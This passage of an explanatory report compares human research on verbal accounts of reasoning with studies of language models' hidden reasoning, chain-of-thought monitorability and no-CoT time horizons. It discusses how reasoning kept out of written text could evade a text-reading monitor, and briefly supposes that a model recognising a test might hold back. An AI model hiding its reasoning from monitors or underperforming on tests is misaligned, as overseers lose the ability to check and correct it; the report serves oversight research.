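| Partway through 368 × 40, after multiplying 4 by 6 | 2,576, the 7 and 2 she has found, a carried 2, and the 3 and 4 still to multiply | 9 | 1 |
| Before the final addition | 2,576 and 14,720 | 9 | 0 |

Most adults can repeat back about seven digits, and here she has to remember more than that while calculating. She might use language to store a number, saying "two, five, seven, six" to herself while she works on the second row. If she had to repeat "the, the, the", she would probably lose the number, but she would still know how to multiply. If she were working on paper, the same distraction should do much less harm.

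People can hold numbers in mind without words while they calculate. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus. Talking disrupted their arithmetic relatively little, whereas people without this training depended more on words.

Stored results don't record all of the reasoning either. The woman with the paper would write 2,576 whether she found 368 × 7 by multiplying digit by digit or by adding 350 × 7 and 18 × 7 in her head.

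## How well people's accounts match their reasoning

S.A. could work out number rules that he could not explain in a sentence. Most people can explain how they solved a problem or why they chose something, but a fluent explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it concerns something the person was paying attention to at the time.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

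For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that these psychologists had failed to distinguish two activities. The first is *thinking aloud*, in which people say whatever passes through their minds while they work, without trying to justify it. The second is *explaining*, in which people say why they did something or how they usually do it, often after they have finished.

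According to their theory, a person can say aloud only what she is attending to, which is held in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. She can report earlier thoughts only if she stored them in long-term memory and can retrieve them. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "seven fives, carry three, 315, then 450, so 765". She can't say how she got from "seven fives" to 35, because the answer came from memory in one step, with no intermediate thoughts to report. With practice, a skill can become automatic. It then typically runs about ten times as fast, and she can't report its intermediate results because they no longer pass through short-term memory.

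If the theory is right, thinking aloud shouldn't change how a person solves a problem, though it may slow her down when she has to put a mental image into words. Explaining her thinking could change how she solves the problem, because she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored. When researchers ask about something she never attended to, she can only infer an answer, perhaps without realising it.

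### Whether talking changes the thinking

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. But people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently, as the theory allows. Both kinds of talking tended to make people slower.

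An average effect near zero could still include effects in opposite directions. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem, and thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of them. One was a choice between gambles, such as a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30. The second gamble is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 against $2.21), but working this out takes tedious multiplication. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on these choices by 20 percentage points, possibly because students worked harder when someone was listening. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they had to add three three-digit numbers in their heads. Accuracy on anagrams and matrix puzzles did not change reliably.

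The drop in addition is not a serious problem for Ericsson and Simon, who had warned in a later book that talking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on memory. The improvement on the gambles is harder for them to explain. However, only six students did each task in each condition, so a few unusual students could have affected the results. The meta-analysis is better evidence about the typical task, but the experiment is a reason to include a silent group when studying a new task, as Russo and colleagues recommend.

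Neither result shows that what people say is accurate. A person could talk without disturbing her thinking and still leave out most of it.

### Problems people solve in steps

The most convincing evidence that people can describe their own steps comes from descriptions that predict their other behaviour. In 1980 Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student, S.F., who could repeat back nearly 80 digits after about 230 hours of practice. He said he turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. The researchers then gave him digits that made no sense as running times, and his recall fell almost to its level before he started practising. He had described his method after recalling the digits, so reports made after a task can be accurate too, at least when they are about something the person did deliberately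 and recently.

Allen Newell and Simon wrote computer programs that went through many of the same steps that puzzle solvers had said aloud. This is weaker evidence, because they used what the solvers said to design the programs. To check a think-aloud report directly, researchers would need a second, equally detailed record of the person's thinking, and Russo and colleagues note that such records hardly exist. The evidence that reports are accurate in step-by-step tasks therefore comes from many partial checks, such as whether the reported steps would produce the answer the person gave.

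People tend to report less when they describe their thinking after a task than during it. In the same experiment, some students solved problems silently and described their thinking immediately afterwards. When they had only their answer to remind them, they made an average of 4.6 statements about each matrix puzzle, compared with 17.7 from students who talked while working. For addition the drop was smaller, from 10.1 to 7.6, and the students forgot early steps more than late ones. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps leading to a decision, when they talked while making it than when they described it later.

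Later reports can also contain too much. When students could see the addition problem again, they made an average of 13.3 statements about it, compared with 10.1 for people reporting while they did the sum. The researchers suspect that some of these statements described what the students must have done rather than what they remembered doing, since anyone who can see the digits can redo the sum and describe that. But some of the extra statements may have been true, because a person adding in her head may not have time to voice every step.

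### Influences people don't notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known challenge to people's accounts of their own reasoning. In one study it describes, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

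In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half of the students who gave a prompted answer would presumably have given it anyway, so their explanations could be right. The other half would not have given it without the word pairs, which their explanations left out.

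People also named influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how moving they found the extract, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the extract without the passage were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect. The researchers concluded that people explain themselves using beliefs about what usually causes what, which an outsider could use equally well. On this view, an explanation is accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible.

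Critics have several good replies. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the designs of such experiments hide the effects from participants. A shopper sees the stockings in only one arrangement and doesn't know what other shoppers chose, so she can't observe that position matters. Ericsson and Simon add that people can't remember information they never attended to, and that questions about it force them to guess. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly report that she chose a pair because it looked finer, even if it looked finer only because it was on the right.

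These replies limit what we can conclude from the experiments, but the shopper's account is still incomplete. If position made the stockings look finer, she reported a real step but missed its cause, so her account fails on coverage but not on faithfulness. If she made up the reason after choosing, it fails on faithfulness too. We can't tell from the stocking study which happened. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the factors they studied may not have been the most important ones. They also say their results don't show that people could never report such processes accurately, for example if interrupted at the right moment. The experiments resemble those in which researchers plant a hint in a language model's prompt, and the results are ambiguous for similar reasons.

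### Explanations for things people didn't choose

Researchers can show that an explanation is invented if they find a case where the stated reason can't have been the real one. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found such cases among patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. When a picture is flashed to the left of where these patients are looking, it reaches only the right half of the brain, which usually can't speak.

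In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. He then chose related pictures from a set, pointing with his right hand to a chicken and with his left to a shovel, which matched the snow. When the researchers asked him about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had received the sight of his left hand choosing the shovel but not the snowy scene, so he explained the choice using the information that half had.

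Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive. P.S.'s case shows that someone can fluently explain an action without access to its cause. We can't infer from his case how often people with intact brains do this, because their speech areas are not cut off in the same way.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to study healthy people and found confabulation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons behind the choice. For three of the pairs, he secretly handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed immediately in only 46 of 354 trials with a swap (13 percent). Including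 people who said later that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 percent. Participants did not notice more often when the faces were less similar.

Some of the explanations must have been invented. One participant had chosen a blonde woman but, holding the photograph of a dark-haired woman, said he had picked her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Many would have suited either face, so we can't tell from the study how often people invented their reasons. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and switched choices.

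This result falls well short of showing that even the explanations of real choices are mostly confabulated, a radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention. A choice between two strangers' faces has no consequences and may take two seconds, so participants may have had little reason to remember it. They may also have looked at the photograph in their hand and truthfully described what they liked about it. Still, the effect isn't limited to faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the other one to taste or smell again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

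### Solutions that come suddenly

In what psychologists call *insight problems*, the obvious approach fails and the solution seems to arrive all at once. Nisbett and Wilson describe a classic example, Norman Maier's 1931 experiment. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless clue before the real one, and they all credited the useless clue.

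Ball and colleagues (2015) suggest that people struggle to describe how they got past an impasse either because the solution comes so quickly or because the process behind it is not reportable. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) made the stronger claim that trying to describe the process can prevent it from working. In their first experiment, they interrupted people after two minutes on each problem. Those who had to write down their strategies solved 36 percent of the problems, while those who did a crossword instead solved 46 percent. A second experiment found the same pattern. In that experiment, people who worked without interruption did about as well as the crossword group, so the crossword had not simply given people a helpful rest.

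Writing about strategies is a form of explaining, so these two results don't conflict with Ericsson and Simon. The later experiments are a greater challenge, because participants received standard instructions to say whatever crossed their minds. The table shows how talking changed the percentage of problems people solved in the last of these experiments and in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025).

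| Experiment | Insight problems | Step-by-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, no hint | 35 points lower | Less than 2 points' difference |
| Schooler and colleagues, with a hint to try new approaches | 22 points lower | 29 points lower |
| Macchi and colleagues | 44 points lower | 50 points higher |

The first row fits the claim that talking disrupts something specific to insight, but the second row fits less well. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people treat ordinary problems as insight problems. They had not firmly predicted this, so the explanation needs a separate test.

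The third row shows the largest effects, but the study used only one problem of each kind, with 30 students in each of the four groups. Talking lowered the success rate from 57 to 13 percent on a puzzle about moving one line in a drawing of a deer, and raised it from 30 to 80 percent on a puzzle about replacing letters with numbers. The students who talked also had to explain their procedure, which makes the study a poor test of plain thinking aloud. Explaining may account for much of the improvement on the number puzzle, since the 2011 meta-analysis found that it tends to help.

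Other attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Macchi and colleagues report that Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found that thinking aloud did not harm performance on any of their insight problems. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who thought aloud, and found that thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones. The harm did not seem to depend in the same way on whether a problem required insight. Ball and colleagues found that people who thought aloud did about as well as those who worked silently, while people who repeated a string of numbers did better than both groups. They suggest that repeating numbers suppresses inner speech, which otherwise keeps people going over the same unproductive ideas.

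The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Ericsson (2002) contrasted the procedures used in this research with ones that let people express their thoughts freely. Even in the later experiments by Schooler and colleagues, the experimenter prompted anyone who had been silent for more than 15 seconds. People often go quiet just before an insight, so the prompts may have made them speak when they had nothing to report. It is therefore uncertain whether thinking aloud prevents insight. There is much better evidence that people can't describe the step that produces an insight. Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts this, because retrieving an idea from memory leaves no intermediate steps to report.

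### What to expect from different tasks

The table sorts the findings by what the person was doing and when they gave their account.

| Kind of task | Account given during the task | Account given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and puzzles with separate steps | Mostly accurate, and fairly complete for steps that last a second or more | Omits many steps, and may add ones worked out from the problem |
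| Recalling facts and using well-practised skills | Gives the result but omits how it came about | Also omits how it came about, and may offer a guess |
| Insight problems | Includes failed attempts but omits the decisive step | Often omits a real hint, and sometimes credits a useless one |
| Preferences and quick judgements | Few of these experiments tested this | Omits unnoticed influences, and sometimes invents reasons |

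The boundaries are not sharp, because the same task can move from one row to another. A child who is learning to add 8 and 5 may count on her fingers and describe every step, whereas an adult just remembers the answer, 13.

Russo and colleagues consider invented thoughts more serious than omitted ones, because researchers will analyse them as if they were real. Listeners may also be unable to spot them, since people explained choices they had never made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. The way a researcher asks about someone's thoughts can help. Ericsson and Simon imagine an experimenter who wants to know whether a solver aimed for a particular subgoal. If the experimenter names the subgoal and the solver says yes, the evidence is weak, because she could agree without remembering anything. The evidence is better if she names the subgoal herself when asked whether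 she had any, though the question reveals what the experimenter hopes to hear. It is strongest when she mentions the subgoal unprompted while describing what she did, and the rest of her solution is consistent with it.

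## Whether findings about brains apply to language models

People can solve logic problems without the grammar to state them, and their accounts of their own reasoning often leave things out. It is tempting to conclude that a model's chain of thought must leave out much of its reasoning too. The argument goes like this:

1. People can reason without language.
2. Language models resemble people in whatever way makes this possible.
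3. So models can reason without language, and a monitor that reads only text will miss that reasoning.

The first premise is in fairly good shape, at least for people who have lost grammar but kept many word meanings.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because "language" changes its meaning. In the first premise it means the medium of thought, but in the conclusion it means the text a model writes, which is what a monitor reads. A thinker who doesn't think in words may still write down every partial result. For the argument to work, models would have to resemble brains both in keeping reasoning separate from language and in being able to finish reasoning without writing it down.

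### Two kinds of competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) uses the brain evidence to divide a model's abilities in two. *Formal* competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as writing "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". *Functional* competence is using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Models at the time had good formal competence but were unreliable at functional tasks. The paper suggests that a model might need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do.

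Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so their uneven performance is no longer a good reason to think the two abilities are separate. But researchers can look for separate mechanisms directly.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if adults use different mechanisms for language and thought, the two may not have developed separately. This objection seems stronger for models than for people, because a child handles cups before she can talk about them, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows about cups from text. However, an ability can stop depending on the language through which someone learned it. S.A. learned to count in words and could still calculate after he had lost much of his language.

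### Looking for a language network

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the neuroscientists' localiser to 18 language models. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, all twelve words long, and recorded its hidden states after every layer. Each number in a hidden state counts as one unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. The researchers kept the units that most reliably responded more to sentences than to invented words, usually the top 1 percent.

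They then set those units to zero in ten of the models. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers zeroed the same number of random units instead, most of the example models still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", though one wrote "lamb" instead of "dog". The language units responded much like the brain's language network. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least active for scrambled nonsense. They also responded more to English than to equations or computer code.

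The method worked less well for reasoning. Only three of the ten models had units that seemed specialised for the kind of task that engages the multiple demand network, and only four had them for reasoning about other minds. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing these units harmed mathematical performance no more than zeroing random units did, and on one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the *least* active units did the most damage. Zeroing the supposed mathematics units also harmed performance on false-belief stories more than zeroing the units the researchers had chosen using such stories.

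The language units are also disputed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units in a model can have values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and that interfering with these units ruins almost everything the model does. A localiser based on differences in activity could select them by accident. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a statistic that divides each difference by how much the unit varies, so units with large values have no automatic advantage. But a unit's value may almost never be zero, so setting it to zero could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to language.

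### Whether reasoning uses different neurons

To match the aphasia cases, a model's reasoning would have to survive the loss of its language units. Hanna and colleagues tested for a separation between language and reasoning by finding the circuit, a small set of connections inside the model, behind each of ten tasks in five fairly small models. In one task, for example, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers replaced the activity in every connection outside the proposed circuit with the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still strongly preferred "are", the circuit contained most of what the task needed. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85 percent of the model's performance.

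They then compared the circuits in two ways. The first column of numbers shows the share of connections two circuits have in common, out of all connections in either. The second shows how well one task's circuit performs the other task, where 1 means as well as the whole model. All figures are medians.

| Pair of tasks | Shared connections | Performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
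| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

If models had a single language network like the brain's, pairs of formal tasks should share many connections, but they share hardly more than other pairs of tasks. The second measure shows a clearer division, since circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, though they still kept little of the model's performance. The formal tasks covered several aspects of language, including forming plurals of invented words and knowing that roses are flowers. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined a narrower part of grammar and found that the units used for different types of agreement overlap.

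The best evidence for separate reasoning neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each problem had a nearly identical counterpart with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how strongly that activity affected the choice of answer. A neuron scored zero if its activity didn't change or didn't affect the answer.

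They kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. On average, these neurons overlapped by 12.9 percent between tasks of the same kind and 3.0 percent between tasks of different kinds. The researchers then disabled one task's neurons by setting each to the value it would have had for the twin problem, which avoids the main objection to zeroing. They tested the model on the other tasks with those neurons disabled.

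| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The first row is the closest parallel to S.A. When the researchers disabled the models' language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. When they disabled physical reasoning neurons instead, the models wrote fluent sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

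These numbers may exaggerate the separation. Several of the language tasks test variations of one rule, that words like "this" and "these" must match their noun, so it is unsurprising that they share some neurons. Many of the arithmetic and code problems have numbers as answers, and some of the neurons they share may help the model produce a number rather than work it out. GPT-2, an old model, also showed the broad split between language and everything else, even though it did no better than guessing on the reasoning tasks. The split can therefore appear without the ability to do the reasoning, perhaps because grammar tests and reasoning problems look so different. But GPT-2 did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so the finer divisions in the larger models probably reflect what those models can do.

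The match with the brain is also weaker than it seems. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic because they expected both to engage the multiple demand network. But in the scans by Kean and colleagues, harder syllogisms did not increase that network's activity. Syllogisms may fit better with the separate areas for abstract reasoning that Kean's group described in 2025, which respond to both deduction and multiplication. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

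### Separate functions in the same neurons

Results like these depend partly on what researchers count as separate. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units selective for Chinese or English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units damaged Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units clearly damaged English more than Chinese in only five. The degree and even the direction of the separation depended on whether the researchers ranked units by their activity or by their effect on the model's predictions.

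Two functions can also be independent while using the same neurons. Suppose one function depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and the other on the difference. If the neurons have values of 5 and 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Disabling either neuron changes both the sum and the difference, so it disrupts both functions. Changing the values to 1 and −1 makes the sum 0 but leaves the difference at 2, so it disrupts only the first function.

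Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for hidden divisions of this kind. In one small network that had learned several tasks, two of the tasks had a separation score of 0.00 when the researchers disabled individual neurons, and 0.47 when they looked for combinations of neurons instead. They also report that grammar and meaning separate in this way in language models. The low overlap that Hanna and colleagues found among language tasks therefore doesn't rule out a shared language system. The same caution applies to brains, because each voxel contains too many neurons for a scanner to distinguish such combinations.

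### Concepts shared between languages

Anthropic published another kind of evidence in March 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the answer through *features*, patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept. Some features, including those for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

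So the model did not work out the answer entirely in English and then translate it. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) links models to brain areas that represent a concept in whatever form it arrives. Both results support the view that hidden states contain more than words. But a code that is neutral between French and Chinese could still have a sentence-like structure, as Fodor thought the human inner code did. Such a code also doesn't necessarily hide anything from a monitor, since in this example the model turned its concept of largeness into a written word almost immediately.

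### Where brains and transformers differ

The second resemblance is much weaker. The brain can feed results back into itself, so S.A. could test one number rule after another in silence. An ordinary transformer can return a result to its earlier layers only by writing it down, which limits how many dependent steps it can take between tokens.

A model with separate reasoning neurons still has this limit. On a long problem, it is therefore less like S.A. than like someone who can do each step easily but forgets the result unless she writes it down. She reasons without language, but most of her partial results are still on the page.

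Perhaps brains separate language from reasoning for reasons that don't apply to models. Kean and colleagues ask whether the split is an accident of evolution or inevitable because the tasks are so different, and suggest that neural networks could help answer this. Han and colleagues, who share a senior researcher with that team, take their results as evidence that the split is not an accident. The brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, so evolution may have favoured using only a few neurons for each task. Training a language model doesn't penalise using many neurons, but the models in Han and colleagues' study still developed specialised neurons.

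They suggest that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model might have to deduce who was in the house, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet, all at once. If the same neurons did all of this, improving one ability during training could damage another. This explanation is plausible, but a language model is not a fully independent test of it, because models learn from text by people whose brains already have these divisions, and people write about algebra, bullets and motives in different ways. Even if the explanation is correct, it concerns only the first resemblance. It gives a reason for separating language from reasoning, but not for leaving reasoning unwritten.

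### Solving times and token counts

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how long people took to solve problems with how much a reasoning model wrote before answering. In four areas of reasoning, the model wrote longer chains of thought for problems that took people longer. It also wrote more for the types of task that took people longer overall.

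Many different methods would produce this pattern. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes longer than adding two three-digit numbers, whether a person does it in her head, a clerk uses an abacus or a model writes out each column, because there are more digits. To avoid this problem, Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used tasks in which the solver has to find the best explanation for some facts, since their difficulty is less obvious from their form. People and models still matched to some extent in effort and tended to make similar mistakes. The match in effort improved when the models could explore several lines of reasoning.

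*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's reasoning budget did not change how well its effort matched people's. The paper tested only two models from one family, and it notes that token count is a coarse measure of computation, since a model may do more work on some tokens than on others.

None of these studies shows that the model used the reasoning it wrote. De Varda and colleagues argue in a reply to one critic that the length of a chain of thought can track human effort even if the chain is unfaithful. A model could write more on hard problems while the steps that determine its answer occur in its hidden states and never appear in the text.

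However, the comparison does not fit easily with the argument from brains. It matches the time people spend thinking, often in silence, with the text that models write. If the extra text helps models reach their answers, they do in writing some of what people do silently, and a monitor can read more of a model's reasoning than an observer could learn by watching a person think.

### What has to be measured in models

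The brain evidence shows that reasoning without words is possible in principle, because at least one kind of system does it.

A study by Han and colleagues provides more direct evidence that models can reason without writing. The models had to answer every problem with the next token, so they had no chain of thought to rely on. Their average accuracy was still between 81 and 85 percent, depending on the kind of task. The problems were small, such as adding two numbers or judging how someone feels after losing a competition, so these results don't imply that a model could plan sabotage without a chain of thought.

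Researchers can't use brain scans to determine how much a given model can do without writing out its reasoning, because that depends on the model's layers and training and can change with every release. They have to measure this ability directly in each model, and test separately whether the model uses the reasoning steps it does write.

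## How much a model works out without writing it down

The simplest way to measure no-CoT capability is to give a model a problem and make it answer immediately. Researchers usually express the difficulty of the problems it can solve as the time a skilled person would need. A result of "forty minutes" is therefore the person's time, and the model itself answers within moments.

### Turning scores into minutes

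*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, tests GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, on 37 sets of problems. In 31 of the sets the answer is a single token, so the model has one forward pass to find it. In the other six it writes a longer answer, such as a program, without writing out any working. The researchers instructed Astra to make the answer the first token of its reply and checked that it used almost no hidden reasoning.

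Each problem has an estimated human time. Models usually do worse as this time increases, so the researchers fit a curve to the success rates, after adjusting for lucky guesses. The *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve passes 50 percent. With h for the horizon and t for the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

odds of success = (h / t)^a

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *a* sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. In one of the curves for Astra, *h* is 18.7 minutes and *a* is 0.554. On this curve, Astra would solve about 84 percent of problems that take a person one minute, 80 percent of those that take about a minute and a half, and 26 percent of those that take two hours. Because success declines gradually on both sides of the horizon, a model can fail at a very short problem or solve one much longer than its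 horizon.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses mathematics problems to measure how well a model reasons without writing out a chain of thought (its no-CoT capability). The figures here come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

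Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are. The LessWrong post cites the institute's earlier estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics, so the exact number is probably not very stable. But 30 and 40 are much closer to each other than either is to 6.

The post's estimate for Astra is "probably" between 15 and 40 minutes, but it depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would do on longer problems. Astra got at least 98 percent of the answers right in ten of the 37 sets, and the suite has few problems that take a person many hours. Without enough failures, it is hard to tell where the halfway point on a fitted curve lies. When the researchers fitted a curve to the 31 short-answer sets alone, they got a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. They then added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. This lowered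 the horizon to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

A reader objected that the original curve predicted some success on such long problems, so the assumption must rest on other evidence. The reply was that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would be surprising if it could do a day's work in one pass. That seems reasonable, but it gives no basis for choosing how many imaginary sets to add. The middle estimate is between 1.1 and 1.6 hours with one extra set, depending on the length of its problems, and between 13 and 28 minutes with twenty.

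The raw scores are better evidence of an improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of the 37 sets, and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Some of this difference could come from the prompt, because the researchers used a new one for Astra that helped stop it from reasoning in text. The table gives some of the results, with Astra's horizon for each kind of problem in the last column where the data allow an estimate.

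| Problems | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra's horizon in mathematics is nearly a hundred times its horizon in KenKen, so an average over all the sets depends on which kinds of problems the researchers included.

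All these results are also more likely to understate the models' ability than to overstate it. A different prompt might bring out more ability, and a model that recognises a test might hold back, as another reader of the post pointed out.

### Better prediction, more unwritten reasoning

OpenAI found in its November 2026 study that no-CoT reasoning improves as a base model's *perplexity* falls. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. If a model gave the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The model did as well as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, the inverse of 1/4.

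One likely reason for the link is that pretraining resembles a no-CoT test. The model gets a single forward pass to predict each token, and human text often includes a result without the working behind it. For example, a price list may end with a total. A model will predict that total better if it can add up the prices within the pass.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence from several sources and finds the same strong correlation. The post asks all leading developers to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, it is awkward for anyone who relies on monitoring. Developers could avoid a technique that directly trains a model to hide its reasoning, but lower perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, and it makes models better at nearly everything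 else.

No-CoT reasoning also depends on a model's architecture. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives a formula for how much room an ordinary transformer has for unwritten serial work:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Here width is how many numbers each hidden state contains, length is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of about a million tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17), or 5,340. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

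Openly available models have gained little depth in recent years because their developers have mostly let them write longer chains of thought instead. But running the same layers twice before each token could add as much depth to a model as years of ordinary growth. According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra loops its layers in this way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* says that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a large part of it.

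A model's depth limits how many steps fit into a forward pass, and anyone who knows the model's design can calculate it before training begins. No-CoT tests measure how much useful reasoning the model does within that limit, which depends on what it has learned and so partly on the quality of its pretraining.

### Questions with several hops

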